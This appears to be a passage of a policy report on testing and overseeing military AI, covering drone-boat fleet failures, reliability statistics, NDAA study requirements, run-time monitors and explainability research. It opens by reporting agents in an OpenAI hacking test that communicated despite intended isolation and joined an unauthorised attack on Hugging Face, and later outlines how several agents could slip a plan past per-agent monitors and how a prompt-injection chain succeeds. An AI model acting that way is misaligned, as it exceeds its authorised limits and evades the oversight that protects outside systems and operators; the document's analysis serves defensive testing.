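The best-documented case is civilian. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on an incident at OpenAI the previous month. During a test of hacking ability, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they communicated with one another.

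A test of one agent alone could not have measured how many others would join in. But this was one incident, and the agents influenced each other, so the 700 agents are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. That makes 58 per cent a poor estimate of how many agents would join next time.

Repeated runs give better estimates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has counted unsanctioned actions by agents in a series of 122 runs. A series of that length is almost certain to include at least one example of something that happens in 5 per cent of runs. For something that happens in 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no examples is

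0.99^122 ≈ 0.29

or 29 per cent. An army that runs thousands of agents a day would meet such behaviour daily, even if the test had shown none.

Some of this evidence applies to the military. GenAI.mil offers models from OpenAI, and military agents will also share information and pursue goals over many steps. A command that relies on keeping its agents separate should check that they are, and test them in groups of about the size it plans to use.

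Other parts of the evidence do not apply to military systems. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking task, while an agent that drafts a fuel plan has a different goal and usually far fewer tools. Classified networks without a link to the internet limit how far a mistake can spread. An officer who must approve each order can stop a bad one if he reads it first. The findings are also weak evidence about drone boats, whose makers have not reported any comparable behaviour. The boats' accidents involved mistaken commands, stalled software and a tow rope, and there was no sign that the boats had pursued an unauthorised goal.

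### Simulating many systems

A 2023 US law calls for a study of how AI systems interact and of the risks as they gain more agency. Simulation is the best place to begin because it saves time. The Navy would need 150 fleet launches to find the shared fault, which could take years at sea, but a computer could simulate them overnight.

Researchers can add faults to the simulation, such as a stalled engine, a late message or a wrong position. If each of 30 boats can have 10 different faults, there are 300 single faults and 44,850 pairs. At a minute per run, a thousand processors could test every pair in about 45 minutes. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test one by one, so software would have to search for the damaging ones.

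A simulation can only show what its builders included, so one without tow ropes would have missed the June accident. The three accidents of 2025 are therefore a good first test of a simulator. Researchers who have not seen the investigation reports could build one from the boats' specifications, and others could check whether it ever produces a mass stoppage, a runaway under tow or a collision with a stalled boat. If it produces none of these, the Navy should not rely on it to clear a fleet for use.

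Tests at sea are still necessary, and they should include lost links. DARPA's SABER red team, for example, could jam several vehicles at once.

### Monitors with a simple fallback

A run-time monitor is a small program that checks a larger one as it runs and switches control to a backup if the larger one breaks a rule. The autonomy software on a boat may be too complicated for engineers to examine completely, but the monitor contains only a few rules, so they can examine every line of it. The backup is equally simple and can slow, turn or stop the boat.

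To prevent a collision, the monitor must act while there is still room to stop. The distance needed is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes or reversed engines take effect, and a the rate of slowing. At 15 metres a second, with a delay of one second and a slowing rate of 2 metres per second squared, the boat needs about 71 metres. With a spacing of 80 metres, the monitor has 9 metres to spare, or about 0.6 seconds. If the delay is two seconds, it has already acted too late. A designer can use this calculation to set a larger spacing or a lower speed limit before anyone launches a boat.

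The June accident suggests another rule, that the engine should stay in neutral while a tow line is attached, whatever message arrives. The physical button does something similar. Enforcing the rule in software would require a sensor on the line, which could also fail.

In the May test, the boats' automatic fallback was to idle. Idling may have been the correct response for each boat, but it created a hazard when so many did it together. Researchers should therefore measure what happens when 5, 15 or all 30 monitors act in the same minute. They should also count false alarms, because if each monitor wrongly takes over once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 30 has a false takeover about every 33 hours.

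Monitors for software agents would check actions rather than distances. A monitor could block messages to any system not on an approved list, cap how many files an agent may change, and hold every order until a named officer approves it. The fallback could be a mode that lets the agent read but not send or change anything. A monitor that checks one agent at a time may miss a plan in which several agents each take a harmless step, so someone also has to monitor the messages between agents and be able to pause the whole group.

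### Different software on different boats

The Navy could split the 30 boats evenly between two autonomy programs. If each program independently has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that stops all the boats running it, the chance of losing all 30 to these faults falls from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, but the chance of losing at least 15 rises from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. Splitting the fleet therefore reduces the risk of mission failure if 15 boats can still do the job, but increases it if the mission needs 25.

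Programs written separately can still share mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two cases. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Language models from different companies may also share mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text.

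A second program also requires more training and testing and adds interfaces that can break. The source who spoke to Reuters blamed the 2025 accidents partly on systems that failed to communicate. The Navy has some experience with mixing software, because the June test used some boats with L3Harris software and others with Anduril's.

Delaying updates on some boats is a cheaper way to get some variety in their software. If a third of the boats keep the previous version for two weeks, a fault in the new one cannot stop them during that time. They also go without its security fixes, so urgent fixes may have to reach every boat at once.

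### Logs that allow a reconstruction

After a group failure, investigators need to know what happened first. Each boat should record its software version, its mode, the commands it received and who sent them, its sensor readings, and the reason it rejected any input. The boats' clocks must agree, because if one is two seconds fast, a collision that followed a stall may appear to have come before it. Thirty boats that each record a megabyte a second would produce about 2.6 terabytes a day, which fits on a few ordinary drives. The boats should encrypt these logs in case an enemy captures one.

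For software agents, the log should include each instruction, the documents the agent read, its messages to other agents and every action it took. Such a log can reveal a plan, so the command has to restrict who can open it. Running the agents again may not reproduce a failure, because a language model's output is partly random. Investigators can instead replay the recorded messages to one agent many times and count how often it makes the same mistake.

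Investigators could probably determine what went wrong in the May test from good logs. If every boat rejected the same command within the same second, they should look at that command and the shared settings. If the boats stopped one after another over several minutes, a fault on one may have spread to the rest through the messages between them. The Navy could publish this finding without revealing anything about the boats' sensors or missions, and other companies that build autonomy software could then test their own for the same fault.

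## The study Congress ordered in 2023, and the Pentagon's capacity to test AI

Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a broad study of such failures in December 2023, more than a year before the drone boats stopped and more than two years before the Minab strike. The order is in section 1545 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2024, the yearly defence policy law. It gave the defence secretary one year to study how well AI-enabled military applications work, what research they need, and how vulnerable they are in privacy, security and accuracy.

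### What the study had to cover

U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) required the Pentagon to first assess what research would make these systems more explainable and interpretable, and how the results would get from the laboratory to users. The law doesn't define "explainable" or "interpretable". Engineers usually call a model interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly, as with a short list of rules, and explainable if a separate method can give reasons for its answers. For example, nobody can follow the millions of parameters in a tank detector, but software can highlight the pixels that most affected its answer.

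The study also had to cover foundation models, which the law defines as generative models that are trained on broad, unlabelled data and can do different tasks with little further training. The definition covers the chatbots on GenAI.mil but not a detector trained on labelled photographs of tanks, which still falls under the study's general terms. The Pentagon had to judge whether its testing and auditing were good enough to assess foundation models over time. This is difficult because suppliers often replace their models, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

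Congress also asked how AI systems affect one another, and what changes as they gain agency and choose more of their own steps towards a goal. The Pentagon had to consider whether it could still detect "emergent" behaviour, which appears in a group of systems but not in any member alone. The drone boats that became a hazard by idling together are a simple example.

Another part of the study concerned decision support in a contested environment, where an enemy may jam links, break into networks or destroy equipment. A tool such as the Maven Smart System is survivable if it keeps working there, and traceable if someone can later establish which data and which model version led to a recommendation. Designers may have to trade survivability against traceability, because a tablet that works offline must store records that an enemy could capture.

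Finally, the Pentagon had to identify the metrics, test facilities, audit tools and staff it would need to keep making these assessments, and any necessary research it was underfunding. The list of research gaps could be the most useful part for scientists. The US government already pays for some relevant work, such as SABER's field attacks and TrojAI's search for backdoors, but outsiders can't easily tell which research has no funding.

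### No public copy of the report

The Pentagon had to give Congress an interim briefing by 19 June 2024 and the final report by 22 December 2024. The report had to be unclassified but could include a classified annex. No public copy has been found.

That doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law required it only to send the report to the congressional defence committees. The committees may have had the report since 2024, they may have received it late, or it may be unfinished. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the unclassified part or confirming that the report doesn't exist. Researchers would then know whether they were repeating work the government had already done.

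Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described an annual report that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI. If every report took that long, 1,400 of them would occupy about 150 people for a year. Michael wants AI to draft such reports from existing papers, which may work well for routine updates. It would work poorly for the section 1545 study, because that study probably needed new tests, and a language model without test results to summarise may invent them.

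Section 1544 of the same law also required the Pentagon to have, by 20 April 2024, a process for checking whether an AI technology complied with a test framework, and for reporting and fixing any that did not. If a fix failed, the Pentagon had to stop using the technology until it found a fix that worked. These requirements can only work if someone tests the technology.

### Bug bounties and crowdsourced testing

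A bug bounty pays people for finding flaws in a system. Section 1542 required the Pentagon's AI chief to develop one for foundation models by 19 June 2024 if funds were available. But the law provides only that he "may" carry it out, so he could have complied by writing a plan. The requirement also doesn't cover image detectors, in which outside researchers have found serious weaknesses too.

The Pentagon has tried something similar with its own staff. In January 2025 it announced the results of a trial in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, which shows that people who know a field can find many problems in a short time. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many prompts they tried and how many findings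 were duplicates. Clinicians are well placed to notice a wrong dose, but may be less likely to think to test a model by hiding an instruction in a patient's file.

The number of flaws that testers find is hard to interpret without some idea of how many they missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method could help here. Suppose two teams test the same chatbot separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the estimated total is

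40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap between their findings. But an official would still learn more from the estimate than from the number 58 alone.

### Rules on security and incident reports

Two years later, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon until 16 June 2026 to adopt a department-wide security policy against threats such as prompt injection, model theft, tampering and malicious code in model files. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August, including on the risks of staff using AI software without authorisation. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline, and the law does not require it to publish the policy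 or the report.

Section 1512 concerns security and leaks, so a policy under it would not have helped Maven recognise vehicles in a jungle. Section 1533 of the same act is more relevant to that problem. It requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1534 adds a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without endangering working networks.

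Neither law set up a central record of what goes wrong. The House Armed Services Committee proposed one in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. The bill's definition of an incident covers any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's briefing *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026). The false report about the Chinese ship would probably count, even though officials stopped the operation in time. With a shared record, the analyst's command might have known about similar earlier errors.

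Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report under the proposal. The draft gives contractors fairly weak protection, since it bars the Pentagon only from punishing a company "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein warns that companies may become less willing to show the Pentagon unfinished models if doing so could expose them to broad reporting of vulnerabilities. This concern is reasonable, and the Pentagon could address it by separating flaws found in early development from those found after a system enters service. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, and it depends on pilots believing that an honest report will not be used against them.

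The House passed its bill, which included the reporting programme, on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. In early December, negotiators were expected to release a final text within days, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, so it was still undecided whether the programme would become law. A separate Senate bill, which was in committee in October, would require the largest AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about any incident that poses an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

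MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee also put a framework for rapidly deploying AI models in the same bill. The two measures could work well together, because a military that deploys models faster has more need to learn quickly from their failures.

### The argument over speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that month that it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to take months or years. According to KJZZ, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".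 Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

Delaying a new model for testing can also do harm. Suppose an old model makes a serious mistake in 6 per cent of documents and a new one in 3 per cent. If staff produce 100,000 documents a day, keeping the old model adds 3,000 flawed documents a day, or 90,000 over 30 days of testing. The old model may also have a security flaw that the new one fixes. In Ukraine, a six-month approval process would have kept Maven's failing detectors in use after their replacements had been trained.

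Supporters also want clearer lines of authority. The Pentagon moved its AI office under Michael after complaints that its innovation bodies had overlapping responsibilities, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Many critics see the same problem, including Republican congressman Don Bacon, who said in 2025 that the department had too little clarity about "who is responsible for what", Military Times reports.

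Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to put frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, which includes checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

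They also argue that skipping tests can slow adoption, because operators stop trusting a tool after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. Maven's history supports this, since the troops in Somalia disconnected it within months. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not said how they are progressing. The delay suggests that waiving rules is not enough to produce working systems on time, although its cause is unknown.

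The strength of each case depends on how much damage a mistake can do. The calculation about documents assumes that the two models' mistakes are equally harmful. If the new model makes half as many drafting errors but is more likely to follow instructions hidden in an enemy document, an intelligence office may be better off with the old one. Thirty days is probably enough to test a chatbot that fills in travel forms, since a bad form is easy to correct, but it is a short time to test a model that ranks targets. The Pentagon could adopt a new model quickly for travel forms and require more evidence before using the same model to rank targets.

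### Who is available to test

GAO's October 2026 report gives the best public evidence of whether the Pentagon has the staff to test AI. As of February, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The working council that shares advice between the department's components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the ten components that GAO surveyed had problems during that gap that working together might have eased, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

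GAO also asked about ten AI projects, one in each component. Officials from four projects said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, which include verification and real-time monitoring. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. Most of the projects had at least begun to apply the tenets.

Ten projects are too few for a precise estimate. If GAO had chosen them at random and three officials did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment, the share across the department could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. GAO did not choose them at random, so even that range may be wrong. The staffing figures are more reliable because they are complete counts, but they cover only one small division, and the armed services and suppliers also test AI. The total number of testers is hard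 to establish because the Pentagon has not finished identifying its own AI workforce. GAO had already recommended that the Pentagon assign someone to do so, and the recommendation remains open even though the Pentagon submitted a plan in August 2024.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out.

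The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which oversees trials of major weapons in realistic conditions, has also lost staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. The cut left fewer people outside the armed services to question a favourable test result. It did not halve the number of trials, because the services kept their own test agencies.

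The shortage of methods is older than these cuts. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force still lacked mature, standard methods for testing AI and recommended that it put a senior leader in charge of that testing. In December 2025 GAO found that weapons testing in general lacked some practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated short rounds (Jamison, 2025, *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*).

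By a rough calculation, the 30-day rule could require about 12 people for grading alone. If a test has 3,000 answers and a person takes ten minutes to grade each, grading takes 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. If each of the eight companies releases a new version every two months, four versions need testing each month. Software can grade some answers, but people must check the software, write new questions and investigate failures.

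### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Testers often want to know how much they can conclude from a test without any failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

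p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
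| 10 per cent | 29 | 46 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 per cent | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01 per cent | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A 1 per cent failure rate may be acceptable for a tool that sorts travel claims, but at that rate a tool that checks 1,000 targets a day would fail about ten times a day. Showing that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Software can run that many trials overnight, but a test range with real vehicles could not complete them in years.

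A strict test also rejects some good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the permitted rate, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Officials may then be tempted to let the supplier try again. If a system that fails 1 per cent of the time takes the test ten times, with new trials each time, its chance of passing at least once rises from about 5 per cent to about 40 per cent. The test report should therefore list every attempt.

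Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenes, each filmed from ten angles. If the detector always gets all ten views of a scene right or all ten wrong, the test is worth only 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5 per cent instead of 1. In less extreme cases, testers can estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of views of each scene and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With ten views and a ρ of 0.5, 300 trials are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5 per cent.

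The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A claim about four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and two sensors covers 24 combinations, which would take 7,200 trials at 300 each. Researchers could reduce that number by showing that the system performs similarly in some of the combinations.

None of these limits apply to security. An enemy looks for the rare input that causes a failure and then uses it repeatedly. A detector that fails on one paint scheme in 10,000 is very reliable if the schemes it sees are random, but an enemy who finds the one that fails can paint every tank with it.

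### Testing again after an update

An update makes earlier test results less relevant, and it is hard to know by how much. The safest assumption is that earlier trials without a failure no longer count, but a team that gets a new version every month cannot run 30,000 field trials on each.

An average score can also stay the same when a system starts failing on different cases. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on 50 of 1,000 test cases, but 40 of the new version's failures are on cases that the old one got right. Both score 95 per cent, but operators who have learned where to distrust the old version will now check the wrong cases. In experiments reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that updates that improved the AI's accuracy could make people and AI perform worse together, because the updated AI made new mistakes that users did not expect.

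One approach that requires less review is to run both versions on the same recent data and have people check only the cases where the versions disagree. If they disagree on 4 per cent of 10,000 images, reviewers have 400 to check. This finds most of what the update improved or damaged, but not the mistakes that both versions make, so the team also needs to check a random sample of cases where the versions agree.

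Test questions also become less useful if a developer trains a model on them, because the model's score can rise without any improvement in its work. The Pentagon should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Researchers could measure how quickly test results go out of date. They could take 20 past updates, predict each new version's failures from the old version's results, and compare the predictions with a full retest. If the predictions are accurate for small updates, testers could run the full set of trials only for large ones.

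### Attacking the whole system

In a penetration test, a team tries to break into a working system as an enemy would. When the system uses AI, the team should attack both the model and everything around it. The most serious fault in the Army's prototype network was that every authorised user could open all the data, and nobody would have found that by testing a model alone.

Suppose an attacker wants to change an intelligence report. He has to get a document into the database, get the AI assistant to retrieve it, and get the model to follow an instruction in it. If these steps succeed 30, 50 and 40 per cent of the time, and the results are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability

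0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

or 6 per cent. A test of the model alone would report 40 per cent and make this attack look easier than it is. But if the attacker has ten separate ways to attempt it, each with a 6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 46 per cent. A complete test has to look for those other ways.

If the team fails, officials learn only that this team could not break in within the time it had. The report should state how many days the team worked, what it knew about the model and which methods were off limits. Defenders can also plant a few weaknesses in a copy of the system to see how many the team finds. If the team misses most of them, its failure to break in is not good evidence that the system is safe.

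Such teams are scarce, and Congress has tried to protect some. Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act bars the defence secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a specified certification. This may preserve existing teams, but it doesn't require them to learn how to attack AI.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

The section 1545 study began with explainability because people might catch more mistakes if they could see why a model gave an answer. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school reasoning questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and people did no better with them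 than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

Simpler models can also mislead. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated its price were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

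A military office could easily misread such an effect as success. Suppose a detector makes 100 claims, 70 of them right. Without explanations, analysts accept 80 per cent of the right claims and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the right claims and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims accepted | 56 | 63 |
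| Wrong claims accepted | 12 | 18 |
| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 18 per cent | 22 per cent |

The analysts would accept more launchers and probably report that they trusted the tool more, but they would also accept 50 percent more wrong claims. A trial of explanations should therefore separately count the right and wrong claims analysts accept, and not rely on a survey of how useful people found the explanations.

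Explanations seem to help when they make an answer quick to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot, people followed bad advice less often. A highlighted line in a ship's manifest could work the same way. A chatbot's description of its own reasoning is much harder to check and may be false.

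Engineers can also use explanations to check a model before it enters service. If the highlighted pixels in pictures of tanks are mostly sand, the model has probably learned the wrong clue, and the team can collect better pictures. But the explanation method needs testing too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced models' learned parameters with random ones. Some popular methods still highlighted much the same pixels, so those highlights could not have shown what the models had learned.

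An explanation can accurately describe how an AI tool reached its answer even when the data behind the answer is wrong. If a targeting tool had explained that it recommended the Minab site because the official database listed the site as part of a naval base, the explanation would have been true, but a reviewer who trusted the database would have had no new reason to doubt the target.
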